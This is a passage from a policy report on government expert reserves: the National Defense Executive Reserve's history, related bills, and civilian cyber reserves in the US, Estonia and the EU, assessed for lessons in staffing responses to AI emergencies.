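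Presidents have filled in the rest by executive order. Eisenhower issued the first in February 1956. Johnson replaced it in September 1964 with Executive Order 11179, under which the director of emergency planning approved every member. The director of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) later took over that job. In 1994 Clinton signed Executive Order 12919, which let any agency head set up a unit and left FEMA to coordinate. Obama's Executive Order 13603, signed in March 2012 and now in force, gave the Department of Homeland Security the task of issuing guidance.

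### How a unit works

The fullest account of how the reserve operated is a manual that FEMA issued in September 1982. It survives as an attachment to the National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, a 1987 form about how long agencies should keep members' files.

An agency that wanted a unit first drew up an emergency organisation chart and described each post a reservist would fill. The agency's head approved these documents, and FEMA had to agree to the unit. Agencies were not to give reservists jobs that regular employees already held. Each unit therefore had a list of extra emergency jobs with people assigned to them, which the NSCAI's corps lacked.

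Members could come from industry, trade unions, the professions and universities, but they had to be US citizens. FEMA excluded anyone who might be needed elsewhere in the same emergency, such as military reservists, retired officers with mobilisation orders, and state officials with emergency duties. An AI reserve would need a similar rule, because some of its most likely recruits may also belong to a National Guard cyber unit.

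Members agreed to serve for three years, attend training and exercises, and tell the agency if they became unavailable. If activated, they would "report without delay for full-time government employment". Their employers had to agree to these terms beforehand, and a member who had changed jobs by the end of the term needed the new employer's signature to renew. The agency investigated each member's background and cleared them for at least secret information.

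The National Defense Executive Reserve's design was close to what an emergency reserve needs. The government would know each member's job, her employer would have accepted her absence, and she would already have a clearance. But the promise to report was not binding. Members could resign at any time, and FEMA set no penalty for failing to report.

New members had an orientation, and after that agencies had to offer formal training at least once a year. Members normally had to attend a session each year to renew. They received expenses for training but no pay. They could not act or advise on any matter pending before a federal agency, and in exchange the conflict-of-interest laws did not apply to them while they trained.

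This arrangement makes sense for an oil executive, who might otherwise use a training day to influence energy policy. But it also means that members do none of the agency's real work before an emergency. An executive reservist would arrive with a clearance and a job description but would know the agency mainly from briefings and exercises.

Once activated, most members would become special government employees, so their private employers could choose to keep paying their salaries.

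### Who may activate a unit

Presidents have changed the rule on activation more than any other part of the design.

| Rules | Who decides | What they must find | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA's manual, 1982 | The president, then agency heads | A national emergency, which the president declares | None specified |
| Clinton's order, 1994 | The agency head | An emergency affecting national security or defence preparedness, in which the agency needs the unit for its emergency functions | At least 72 hours, in writing, to the national security adviser |
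| Obama's order, 2012 | The agency head, after the Secretary of Homeland Security makes the finding | An emergency affecting the national defence, in which the agency needs the unit for its emergency functions | Written notice beforehand to the president's homeland security adviser, with no set period |

Under the 1982 rules, FEMA's director would recommend that the president declare a national emergency. The president could then delegate a general power to activate the reserve, and agencies could call up a whole unit or only the individuals they wanted.

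Clinton's order let an agency head make the written finding instead of the president, but the agency head could not delegate the decision and had to notify the White House three days before calling up members. How much this wait would have slowed the response to a fast-moving AI emergency depends on whether the agency was allowed to warn members during it, since they would probably have needed those days anyway to hand over their work and travel.

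Obama's order, as signed in 2012, has no fixed waiting period, so two cabinet members could in principle activate a unit within a day. This allows a faster response than the 2023 reserve corps bill, which had no emergency procedure. Activation paperwork is therefore unlikely to delay an executive reserve, and the condition of the units is a more serious concern.

### Membership and the 1983 audit

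In 1982 FEMA listed 28 Reserve units in ten departments and agencies. Eleven belonged to FEMA, one at headquarters and one in each of its ten regions. Most of the others covered electric power, petroleum, solid fuels, minerals, water, railways, road haulage, barges and shipping. No unit specialised in computing or communications. The planners evidently had a major war in mind, in which the government might have to ration fuel and freight and would want people who had run those industries.

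The General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called, audited the reserve at Congress's request. *National Defense Executive Reserve Program* (February 1983) found that membership was low and few agencies took part. Recruiting varied by agency, most units held no regular training, and the programme had very little money. FEMA's central database of members was inaccurate and incomplete.

GAO did credit FEMA with recent progress, including new rules, identity cards and work on a training plan. The audit came out only five months after the manual, too soon for the new rules to have had much effect, but the reserve was about 27 years old by then. The faulty database is probably the worst of the findings for an emergency, because an agency can train a willing executive in a few days but can't call someone whose recorded address and employer are out of date. AI specialists change jobs often, so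 a register of them would go out of date faster than one of railway managers.

By 1987 the reserve had about 2,300 members in 13 agencies. No law capped the total, but FEMA set a ceiling for each unit. It is unclear whether membership had grown since 1983. The figure shows that a couple of thousand senior people would join an unpaid reserve when the commitment was small and a call seemed unlikely, but it is poor evidence that they would have come if called.

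The reserve appears to have faded after the Cold War, though the evidence is patchy. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had hosted four of the 28 units, at the end of 1995. FEMA still maintained an application form for the reserve in 2009. In 2020 an opinion piece on the website Liberty Nation called it a "little-known program". There seems to be no published count of members since 1987.

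### Whether government has ever used it

Probably no agency has ever activated a unit, though no official document settles the question. Under the 1982 rules, an activation would have followed a presidential declaration of national emergency, which is a public act, so it would probably have left a record. FEMA did not mention any activation when it described the reserve's history and purpose to the National Archives in 1987, and neither does the GAO summary. Since 1994 the paperwork has gone to an adviser in the White House, and the orders do not require anyone to publish it, so a small activation since then could have gone unnoticed.

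The 2020 pandemic was the best opportunity in decades to call up the reserve. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, and the government made heavy use of the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes how officials gave priority to vaccine contracts, subsidised producers of medical supplies, allocated scarce goods and acted against hoarding, but it does not mention a call to executive reservists.

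According to the same report, FEMA acknowledged that it may not have had enough properly trained staff to manage its use of the act, which may have confused other agencies. The reserve was meant to train people from outside government to run such programmes in an emergency. If it stayed idle in 2020, as seems likely, either few usable units were left or officials did not think of calling them. Either way, nobody has a turnout rate for executive reservists, so any estimate has to come from other kinds of reserve.

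### The War Department's call for volunteers

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, is now recruiting for its own unit. Its web page, *National Defense Executive Reserve (NDER)*, invites "senior civilian experts" to express interest through an online form. Members would be on call to provide "rapid response support" in an emergency, along with strategic expertise and analysis. The office in charge, which handles industrial base policy, says it is recruiting because of the "urgent need to revitalize the defense industrial base." The page lists no membership figure, target or closing date.

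The department has had quicker results from a different scheme. In early 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Business Operators for National Defense, which places executives in the department to speed up weapons buying. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Launches BOND Initiative*, he said that 72 former chief executives, chief operating officers and chief information officers were already serving, that the goal was 250, and that the scheme had engaged more than 100 industry experts in 60 days.

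That is a good pace for government, though these recruits could accept more easily than most. Former executives don't need an employer's permission, and many can afford to take a temporary post. Most people who understand current AI models are mid-career and have employers who rely on them.

### The 2025 bill

Representative Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, proposed a new version of the reserve in March 2025. His discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To establish a National Defense Executive Reserve, and for other purposes* (2025), would replace section 710(e) with a much longer section. He introduced the bill that year as H.R. 3561. A summary under the same title on Congress Docket, a site that tracks legislation, matches the draft's main provisions.

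The president would have to set up units in the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security, and could add others. OPM would have 270 days after enactment to write the rules, and the three departments would then have 180 days to create their units. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the units would be due about 15 months later, in March 2028.

Only the president could activate the reserve, and he could not delegate the decision. He would first have to declare a national emergency and specify that he might use the reserve in it. He would then have to determine publicly that activating it was necessary to support the national defence. These conditions would prevent an agency from quietly filling posts with executives from the industries it regulates. They would also make the reserve hard to use for anything short of a national crisis. If an AI system failed badly inside one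 department, for example, the secretary could not call up the department's own unit without the president first declaring a national emergency.

One of the four purposes Nunn listed for the reserve was to set up controls on conflicts of interest before any activation. The draft does not contain those controls, and its list of subjects that OPM's rules must cover does not mention conflicts, though a general clause covers whatever else is needed to manage the reserve. Nunn was right to want the controls in place early, since an emergency is a bad time to negotiate an executive's shareholdings, but the draft leaves the hard work of designing them to OPM.

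Members would have better terms than under the FEMA manual. OPM would set their pay according to their qualifications and expected roles, and could offer other incentives. They would have the same right to return to their civilian jobs as FEMA's intermittent disaster staff, whereas the 1982 rules relied on the employer's consent. But Nunn's draft is weaker on vetting, because it lets OPM decide "whether and how" to issue clearances before activation, while the manual required a secret clearance for everyone.

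The draft would also require the president to use at least one reserve unit to develop a voluntary agreement on a critical national defence issue. Under the Defense Production Act, such agreements let competing companies cooperate with government under some protection from antitrust law. The draft's example is a plan to restore a sector of critical infrastructure after a catastrophic cyberattack, but the president could choose a different subject.

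This may be the bill's most useful idea for AI. Frontier developers might hesitate to share technical details of a dangerous model with one another, partly because they fear antitrust suits. An agreement made in advance could specify what they may share and with whom. The agreement would not require a developer to give its rivals anything it wanted to keep secret.

H.R. 3561 does not appear to have advanced on its own, but some of its language reappeared in a larger bill, H.R. 7688, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representative Warren Davidson introduced it in early 2026 with Nunn and three others, and the House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 on 15 April. According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate as of mid-August.

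H.R. 7688 would let "private persons with unique expertise" volunteer, train and work temporarily in reserve units, though the bill does not define the phrase. Units could work on skills shortages, supply chains and the general strategy for using the act. They could also report to a new subcommittee on emerging technology, which would consider AI along with fields such as semiconductors and biotechnology. The subcommittee would examine how industry and agencies can use a technology to save resources and close gaps in supply. AI therefore appears in the bill mainly as a tool for production, and only incidentally as a possible cause of an emergency.

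The bill would also let agencies hire subject experts quickly, but only to find, assess and approve projects for financial assistance under the act. They could not use this power to bring in AI specialists for other work.

### Keeping the act alive

The reserve has a more immediate legal problem, which is that section 710(e), like most of the Defense Production Act, expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions that are exempt from expiry, which include the rules on voluntary agreements but not section 710(e).

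The act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress revived it until January 2026, then extended it to September through the annual defence authorisation act, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September 2026 contained further extensions. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the text that the Senate Appropriations Committee had published a month earlier, gives the act's new expiry date as 11 December 2026.

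H.R. 7688 would extend the act to 30 September 2031. In June, Representative Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, proposed the same date in a one-paragraph amendment to the defence bill, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It is unclear what became of the amendment. Congress had not finished the defence bill by the end of October and may well settle for another short extension of the act. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) suggested this outcome for the many programmes that expire on the same day.

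Congress has renewed the act more than 50 times, so a permanent end is unlikely. But short lapses are a weakness for a standby reserve. An emergency could easily come during a lapse, when an agency head would have no clear authority to activate a unit. It is also hard to ask an executive for a three-year commitment under a law that expires every few months.

### What the law would allow for AI

While the act is in force, an agency head could set up a unit of AI specialists without waiting for Congress. The orders admit "persons of recognized expertise" from the private sector, which covers machine learning researchers as well as business executives. The section is written for national defence emergencies, but the act defines national defence broadly, including homeland security and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. If attackers used an AI system to shut down part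 of the power grid, the Secretary of Homeland Security could easily make the finding. The case would be weaker if a model gave a bank's customers bad advice.

The main limit is that reservists must serve in "executive positions". Section 710(e) does not define the phrase, so agencies have some room to interpret it. FEMA's manual allowed reservists to "augment executive functions as required by the emergency", and an agency could reasonably count the head of a technical team or the official who decides whether an AI model is safe to switch back on. It would be much harder to justify counting twenty engineers who read logs. A lawful AI unit would probably have to be a fairly small group of senior people who direct others' work.

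Such a group's judgement would still be valuable, but the agency would have to find engineers elsewhere for it to direct. A separate power in the act lets the president employ "persons of outstanding experience and ability", as Neenan and Nicastro describe it. That might bring in some engineers, though section 710(b) makes these appointments unpaid. An agency that hired them this way during an emergency would not have vetted or trained them in advance, as it would with a reserve.

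Executives with an industrial background could also help government obtain computing capacity in an AI emergency. Government might need a large amount at short notice, for example to test a suspect model or to rebuild hospital systems after an attack. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put federal contracts for materials and services ahead of other work. Someone who had run data centres would know how much capacity to ask for, which customers could wait, and how long the transfer would take. The reserve was designed for similar work with petroleum.

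For anything more technical, the training rule would have to change or agencies would have to work around it. Under the 1982 rules, AI specialists could not help an agency evaluate a real model outside an emergency, because that would be advising on a pending matter. Agencies could make them special government employees for the days they did such work, but the conflict-of-interest laws would then apply. Or agencies could train members on a copy of a past incident, using test accounts on the agency's network. That would be cheap, and members would at least have logged in before an emergency.

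The citizenship rule would also exclude a larger share of candidates for an AI unit than it did for the units of the 1980s, because many researchers at American AI companies are foreign nationals. The rule came from FEMA and is not in section 710(e), so Homeland Security could presumably drop it for unclassified work.

Employers' consent could be harder to get than in the 1980s. A railway that lent a manager to the Interstate Commerce Commission gave up one executive among many, and could expect the emergency to involve the whole industry. A frontier AI developer would be lending a scarce specialist to an agency that might be investigating the developer itself or a competitor, and no law would stop it from refusing at the outset.

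## Cyber reserves: experts called up after an attack

Governments have made more progress with reserves for cyberattacks than with any other kind of expert reserve. The National Defense Executive Reserve has probably never sent anyone to work, but volunteers in Michigan and Ohio have helped local governments after attacks, and the European Union pays private firms to be available. Congress has considered a federal cyber reserve since 2021 but has not created one.

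### The federal bills

The idea came from two reports of March 2020. The final report of the National Commission on Military, National, and Public Service proposed a pool of former government experts. In the other report, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission asked Congress to assess the need for a military cyber reserve that could draw on existing links with private companies. Both reports were models for the later bills, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's report *Department of Homeland Security Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act* (2023). In practice the bills followed the first report, because their reservists would be civilians with past government service.

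Senators Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the first bill, S. 1324, in 2021. It would have started pilot reserves in both the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, according to *Senators Rosen, Blackburn and Reps. Panetta, Calvert Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Legislation*, from Rosen's office. In July 2021 a Senate committee approved a narrower version, with one pilot at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks. The Senate passed that version, the *Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act*, on 20 December 2022. The bill died because the House did not pass it before the Congress ended two weeks later.

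Rosen and Blackburn tried again in March 2023 with a separate bill for each department. S. 885 would have put a reserve in CISA, and S. 903, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Defense Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act* (2023), would have had the Army run another. The homeland security committee approved S. 885 by 10 votes to 1 in May, with Senator Rand Paul against, and sent it to the full Senate in September. Supporters also offered a version as an amendment to that year's defence bill (Congressional Record, 2023). Neither attempt succeeded, and S. 885 lapsed in January 2025.

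The Defense Department was no quicker. In the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress asked it to study a cyber reserve, but the department failed to produce the study. In a later act, Congress told it to hire an outside research organisation instead, and withheld some of the money for the Pentagon's principal cyber adviser until the report arrived, according to Federal News Network. Congress wanted a force whose members could serve for up to 365 days. In an amendment on the House Rules Committee's website, Representative Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, had proposed a reserve at Cyber Command, the military's cyber headquarters, with 180-day posts that could run on for two years.

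### How CISA would have called people up

S. 885, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Homeland Security Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act* (2023), is the most developed of these designs. It would let CISA's director activate members after a "significant incident", meaning any incident, or group of related incidents, that causes or is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. The definition excludes incidents on national security systems and on the networks of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

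This bar is much lower than the executive reserve's. Nobody would have to declare an emergency, the harm would only have to be likely, and the director could decide alone. The director would have to notify Congress of every activation but would not have to wait for a reply. The bill also doesn't define "incident" or limit the word to cyberattacks. If a widely used AI system began giving hospitals dangerous advice, CISA's director could plausibly use the same power, although the committee clearly had cyberattacks in mind.

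Once the director had decided, CISA could appoint members to posts of six months or less without a competition. It could also set its own rules on qualifications and recruitment without asking the Office of Personnel Management. Members would be federal civil servants only while they served, and they would have to wait at least 60 days between appointments.

No more than 30 members could serve at once. The Senate's 2022 text capped appointments at 30 "at any time", but the amended 2023 text omitted those words and, read literally, might allow only 30 appointments over the life of the pilot. The committee and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, both understood the cap as 30 at a time.

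Members would need cybersecurity expertise and past employment in government or with a federal contractor. CISA would have to take former federal employees and former members of the uniformed services before people from contractors or state and local government. The preference makes sense for an emergency, but an engineer who had never worked for a government or a federal contractor could not join. That requirement is tolerable in cybersecurity, because the armed forces and government agencies have trained many people who have since left. It would be a bad rule for AI, where many of the people who understand the newest models have probably never worked for a government.

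The bill also excluded current executive branch employees and members of the Selected Reserve, the part-time troops who train regularly and whom the armed forces would call up first. These exclusions stop the government from counting the same person twice. Without them, CISA could borrow an analyst from the Treasury and leave it short-staffed during the same attack. The exclusions do not cover state volunteers, so the same person could be on both Ohio's list and CISA's.

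The bill is weaker on members' obligations. Members would sign an agreement with CISA, but the bill sets no deadline for reporting for duty and no penalty for failing to report. It leaves penalties, pay, training and recruitment to a study. CISA would vet members and pay for any clearances, but with no deadline for finishing either. It would also screen each person before appointment for any "topic or product" that created a conflict of interest, but this could wait until after the attack.

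CISA had to give Congress a plan before starting work on the pilot, and the plan might take 14 months from enactment. Formal guidance was due within two years, and the pilot would end four years after it began. The reserve would therefore have taken about two years to set up. That is quick compared with the Digital Service Academy, but the reserve could not have helped with an attack in the meantime.

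### What 30 reservists would cost

CBO estimated that S. 885 would cost $65 million over fiscal years 2023 to 2028. About $55 million would pay and equip the reservists, and $10 million would run an office of ten new employees to recruit, train and clear them. CBO assumed that a reservist would cost as much as a member of CISA's own cyber defence teams, about $440,000 for a full year. Salary and benefits make up half of that, and the rest pays for network sensors, other equipment and software licences.

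CBO expected CISA to keep all 30 posts full all year, and its estimate depends on this. Because members could serve for up to six months in a year, CISA would need at least 60 of them, each serving half of every year. It would then have 30 extra staff in quiet times and nobody left to call when an attack came. The bill's loose trigger would probably have allowed CISA to use the reserve for ordinary staffing in this way. CBO said that it was unsure when CISA would activate members and that costs would fall in proportion if fewer served. If CISA called all 30 for one three-month emergency in a year, they would cost about $3.3 million at CBO's rate, on top of about $2 million for the office.

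The bill authorised no new money, so CISA would have had to pay from its existing budget. CBO's highest estimate, $19 million a year, is less than 1 per cent of the $2.6 billion that a January 2026 spending bill set for the agency. But that bill also cut CISA's budget by about $300 million, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). In testimony to a House subcommittee in April, Montgomery (2026) described CISA as working "at less than half its capacity". At that capacity, CISA needs a reserve more than it did in 2023, but it is also less able to use one because it has fewer permanent staff to guide reservists.

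Nobody appears to have reintroduced the reserve proposal in the current Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Cyber Ready Workforce Act* (2026), which Rosen and Blackburn proposed in March, would instead provide grants for cybersecurity apprenticeships. Other members have focused on military personnel. In July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a plan to include more military reservists in the Pentagon's cyber units, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate bill calls for tighter reserve component inclusion in cyber mission force* (2025). An amendment to the 2026 defence bill, posted by the House Rules Committee in June, would create a Cyber Force with its own reserve and auxiliary.

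### Michigan's volunteers

Michigan was the first state to set up a volunteer cyber corps. Governor Rick Snyder proposed the Michigan Cyber Civilian Corps in 2013 to respond quickly to large attacks, such as those on the electricity grid or transport. It began work the next year with 33 volunteers and had 59 by July 2017, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2017). Merit Network, a computer network organisation and partner in the project, found early members by word of mouth and grouped them into teams of five, according to GCN (2022). Membership later reached 99, with 120 expected within two months, according to Lansing City Pulse. The same article mentions a proposal by New America, a think tank, for a national corps of 25,000 people on Michigan's model.

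Applicants need at least one to two years of hands-on experience responding to computer incidents or doing digital forensics. According to Communications Today, they undergo background checks, sign confidentiality agreements, and commit to at least ten days of training and meetings a year. In return, the state trains them and protects them from lawsuits over their work. The experience requirement is sensible for an emergency reserve because it selects people who have already done the job under pressure. It also limits recruitment, since people with that experience are the ones their employers most need during a wave of attacks.

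At first the corps could act only if the governor declared a cyber emergency. In November 2017 its manager, Ray Davidson, told Interlochen Public Radio (2017) that he hoped to respond to smaller incidents too. The Michigan Legislature's *Act 132 of 2017* (2017), in force from January 2018, widened the mandate, allowing volunteers to help municipalities, schools, non-profit bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Communications Today dates the wider mandate to 2016, so officials may have changed their policy before the legislature did. Under the act, the affected body asks for help and the state's technology department decides whether to send anyone, according to the text on FindLaw. Requests go through the Michigan Cyber Command Center, according to CISA's *Michigan Cyber Civilian Corps (MiC3)*.

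The corps had still not deployed when Communications Today described it, some time after the 2017 law, but in 2019 it responded to three attacks on local governments. This suggests the old threshold, a governor's declaration of emergency, was part of the problem. Governors rarely declare cyber emergencies, but a town with locked computers will ask for help straight away. The corps may also have needed time to train, and criminals were attacking more local governments by 2019, so the change in the law doesn't fully explain the deployments.

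It is hard to tell how much the volunteers helped. Chris DeRusha, who managed the corps at the time, would not name the victims or say whether the volunteers had repelled the attacks. A state audit criticised the programme. Michigan has not published how long the three deployments lasted. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Deployment of Michigan cyber civilian corps volunteers* (2017), a deployment lasts seven days unless the written order sets another period, and the department can extend it in writing.

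### The Ohio Cyber Reserve

The Ohio Cyber Reserve is made up of civilian cybersecurity professionals and belongs to the state's organised militia, alongside the National Guard. The legislature authorised it in October 2019. In February 2021 the governor placed one member on active duty to help a government agency that the state did not name (Beougher, 2021, *Ohio Cyber Reserve member deployed in cybersecurity response*). The first 11 volunteers finished their training in how to assess a government's security eight months later (Beougher, 2021, *Ohio Cyber Reserve members train to assist with cybersecurity issues*).

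Ohio's reserve had 211 members in mid-2025 and 225 a year later. They are unpaid, even for training, unless the governor puts them on state active duty. Between call-ups they mentor high school cyber clubs and advise public bodies on their cybersecurity weaknesses, according to the Ohio Adjutant General's Department's *Annual Report for State Fiscal Year 2026 / Federal Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The advisory work also helps in an emergency, because volunteers may be called up to help a county whose network they have already inspected.

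Ohio has published more about its deployments than other states. The Ohio Adjutant General's Department's *Annual Report for Federal Fiscal Year 2024 ~ State Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) lists two. In August 2024, three reservists and one National Guard soldier supported the city of Columbus on an on-call mission, at a cost of $12,225. In February 2025, nine reservists and one soldier joined a local body's IT staff in an operation called Guardian Justice. They found and removed the attackers' software at a cost of $28,371, and the victim did not pay the $4 million ransom.

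The department counts the $4 million as a saving, and so does *Ohio National Guard*, an article from DVIDS, the military's media service. That probably overstates the team's contribution, because victims can refuse to pay without any help, and many do. The team made the recovery faster or safer, which is valuable, but nobody has published an estimate of that benefit.

Ohio doesn't give the length of either deployment, but the cost of Guardian Justice, about $2,800 a person, allows a guess. If pay, travel and meals came to $250 to $400 a day, the team worked for roughly 7 to 11 days, which would fit Michigan's default of a week. Military reservists can stay longer. In March 2026, a team of Marine cyber reservists had orders within 36 hours and served for 60 days, according to *Civilian Expertise, Military Speed*, a press release on EIN Presswire.

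Volunteer reserves spend most of their money between deployments. Ohio spent $1,053,080 on its reserve in the year to June 2025, about 26 times what the two deployments cost. The total comes to about $5,000 per member. Michigan's $300,000 for 59 volunteers in 2017 works out at about the same, so $5,000 per member is a reasonable first guess for another state. Ohio deployed 12 volunteers that year, 6 per cent of its members. The turnout rate is unknown because the department hasn't published how many people it asked.

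The National Governors Association (2022) regards Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin as the leaders in this kind of reserve, and other states have followed. Route Fifty's *How Volunteers Can Support Government Cybersecurity* (2022) compared the model to volunteer firefighting and noted that some states also use volunteers to prevent attacks. New Jersey has one of the newest reserves. Its cybersecurity centre is bringing volunteers into its operations to help local governments, schools, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, according to Meadowlands Media's *New Jersey Fighting Hackers With New Civilian Cyber Resilience Corps*. The state does not appear to have published the reserve's membership or reported a deployment yet.

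### Estonia's Cyber Defence League

Estonia created its cyber reserve after a nationwide attack in April and May 2007. During a dispute with Russia over moving a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of the Estonian government, banks and newspapers with traffic for about three weeks. Specialists from banks and internet providers informally helped the government's response team. In 2011 the state made this kind of help permanent by creating a cyber unit in the Estonian Defence League, the country's volunteer defence organisation.

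Members of the Estonian Defence League's Cyber Unit keep their civilian jobs and train in their own time. The state funds the unit through the defence budget. The League checks applicants' backgrounds and admits only Estonian citizens as active members. The unit takes lawyers and other specialists as well as engineers. Public authorities can ask for its help in peacetime, and in a war it would be part of national defence.

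Estonia does not publish the unit's exact size, which is probably in the low hundreds. Even 100 members would be one for every 14,000 Estonians, about four times Ohio's ratio. The memory of the 2007 cyberattacks and a hostile neighbour may help explain the difference, and an American state would struggle to copy either. The threat to Estonia is also specific enough that volunteers know what they would be called up for.

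Little has been published about the unit's deployments. There appears to be no official count, and much of its known activity is training and exercises. The best-documented case of Estonian volunteers responding to an attack is still the three weeks of 2007, before the unit existed. Those volunteers had not enrolled or signed contracts, and they helped largely because the attack was hitting their own employers. This is an encouraging sign that experts will help in a national crisis, but it is one event in a small country where the people involved mostly knew each other.

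### The EU's firms on contract

The European Union's Cybersecurity Reserve consists of incident response services, not volunteers, which the EU buys in advance from private companies. The Cyber Solidarity Act, a regulation in force since February 2025, created the reserve. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it with €36 million over three years.

The size of this reserve is therefore measured in money, or in the working days the money buys. At an assumed price of €1,500 a day for an experienced responder, €12 million a year would buy 8,000 days, or about 31 person-years. That is almost the same capacity as the CISA pilot at full strength, but it would serve a union of about 450 million people.

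Companies must qualify as trusted providers, and their staff must meet standards of competence and integrity, with a security clearance where a member state requires one. A national authority facing a significant or large-scale incident sends a request, and the reserve's administrators must answer within 48 hours. The EU pays for the help, which its own institutions and some non-member countries that take part in its digital funding programme can also request.

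If nobody needs the responders, governments can use the remaining days for preparation, such as testing hospital networks for weaknesses. This gives the companies useful work in quiet years, a need Ohio meets with mentoring and assessments, and lets them learn the systems they may have to repair. The risk is that administrators spend the budget on tests in the spring and have little left for an attack in the autumn.

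It is unclear how often the reserve has responded to a live attack, and there seems to be no published account of how long a deployment lasted. ENISA had already tried the approach on a smaller scale in 2022, when it began buying security testing and incident response from companies on behalf of member states after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That shows the contracts are workable, but not how the companies would cope if ten governments asked for help in the same week.

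### Employees, volunteers or firms

These reserves hold capacity in different ways, and each has a different weakness in a large emergency.

| | Temporary employees (CISA proposal) | Volunteers (Michigan, Ohio, Estonia) | Firms on retainer (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the people | The agency | The state, from applicants | The firm, within contract standards |
| Cost in quiet times | About $2 million a year for the office | About $5,000 a member each year in the two US states | The retainer, partly recovered as testing |
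| Cost when working | About $8,500 a person each week | About $3,000 a person per deployment in Ohio | Covered up to the contracted days |
| Likely length of service | Up to six months | About a week | Until the contracted days run out |
| What goes wrong in a wide attack | Employers resist long absences | Members have to defend their own employers | Other clients want the same staff |

The costs are not quite comparable, because CBO's figure includes sensors and software, while Ohio's volunteers may use equipment that the state or the victim already owns. Still, volunteers are clearly the cheapest way to get a few skilled people to a town hall for a week. They are poorly suited to a three-month federal response, because few employers would give up an engineer for that long without legal protection, and unpaid members have no duty to come.

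Temporary employees can do work that federal rules reserve for government staff, such as deciding what an agency will order a company to do, while contractors can only advise on such decisions. This legal advantage matters more in federal than in local government. Temporary employees also work only for the government, whereas a firm's best responder may be in the middle of a job for a bank when the government needs help.

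Firms are strongest on speed and continuity because they already employ and equip their teams and can replace someone who falls ill. Government also doesn't have to negotiate with dozens of separate employers. But the terms have to be agreed beforehand. In August 2026 the Trump administration launched a programme to enlist vetted companies against foreign cybercriminals, overseen by Homeland Security and the Justice Department (Robles, 2026, *The feds want private companies to take the fight to cybercriminals*). Two months later, officials had still not settled how to pay or protect the companies, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The programme is for attacking criminals and is not a reserve, but an emergency contract would raise the same questions about payment and liability.

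A government that could afford all three would probably want firms for the first days after an attack, temporary employees for the following months, and volunteers for the smaller bodies that the other two would not reach.

### What carries over to AI incidents

Cyber reserves would be directly useful in an AI emergency that takes the form of a cyberattack. If criminals used an AI model to break into a hospital's network, responders would do nearly the same work as in any other attack, finding the intruder, shutting off access and restoring the systems. But there might be many more attacks to respond to. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, told CyberScoop that advanced AI lets more organisations, including smaller ones, launch sophisticated attacks, and he wants CISA to do more to help victims recover.

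Existing reserves could not cope with many victims at once. Guardian Justice used nine reservists to help one local body. Ohio's reserve has 225 members, enough for 25 teams of that size if everyone reported and six if a quarter did. The state has 88 counties, as well as cities and school districts. AI tools may let each responder do more, but attackers would have those tools too.

This approach is harder to apply to an emergency caused by a failing AI system. After a cyberattack, most of the evidence is on the victim's own network, and the victim can let the responders in. If a model that a city bought from a frontier developer starts to behave dangerously, the city has only its own records of the model's prompts and responses. The developer holds the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its training history and the internal tests. A reserve that waits for the victim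 to ask for help, as Michigan's does, could send excellent people who couldn't see what they needed. An AI reserve would need a legal right of access to the developer, or an agreement made with it in advance.

It is also harder to know when work on an AI model is finished. Cyber responders can often rebuild a system from backups made before the intrusion. An agency could go back to an older version of an AI model, but that version might have the same fault without anyone having noticed. Deciding that a model is safe to use again requires new tests and a judgement about how much to trust them. That could easily take longer than the week that volunteers are typically available.

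An AI reserve would also need a different entry test. Michigan can ask for two years of hands-on incident response because thousands of people do that for a living. Far fewer people have investigated a serious failure of an advanced AI model. An AI reserve would have to accept related experience, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or running them at large scale, and then train its members on past incidents. Like Michigan, it could still judge applicants by what they have done instead of by their degrees.

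Conflicts of interest would be more common in an AI emergency than in a cyber one. CISA's proposal to screen responders for conflicts over a "topic or product" would work reasonably well in cybersecurity, where there are many suppliers and a responder with shares in one can work on another's equipment. In an AI emergency, this screening would have the same drawback as the NSCAI's rule that members step aside, and could exclude most of the reserve.

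Two features of the cyber reserves would transfer well to an AI reserve. One is the low threshold for activation. An AI reserve that had to wait for a national emergency would probably stay as idle as Michigan's corps did in its early years. Responding to small incidents would also give members practice, and officials would learn who comes when called. The other is the EU's practice of converting unused days into testing. Government could keep independent AI testing firms on retainer to examine the models its agencies use, so that in an emergency the testers would already know the system and have accounts on it. Some of those firms also earn money from frontier developers, so the contract would have to require them to disclose that work and to put government first when both clients need them at once.

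## The AI National Security Strategic Reserve ordered in 2026

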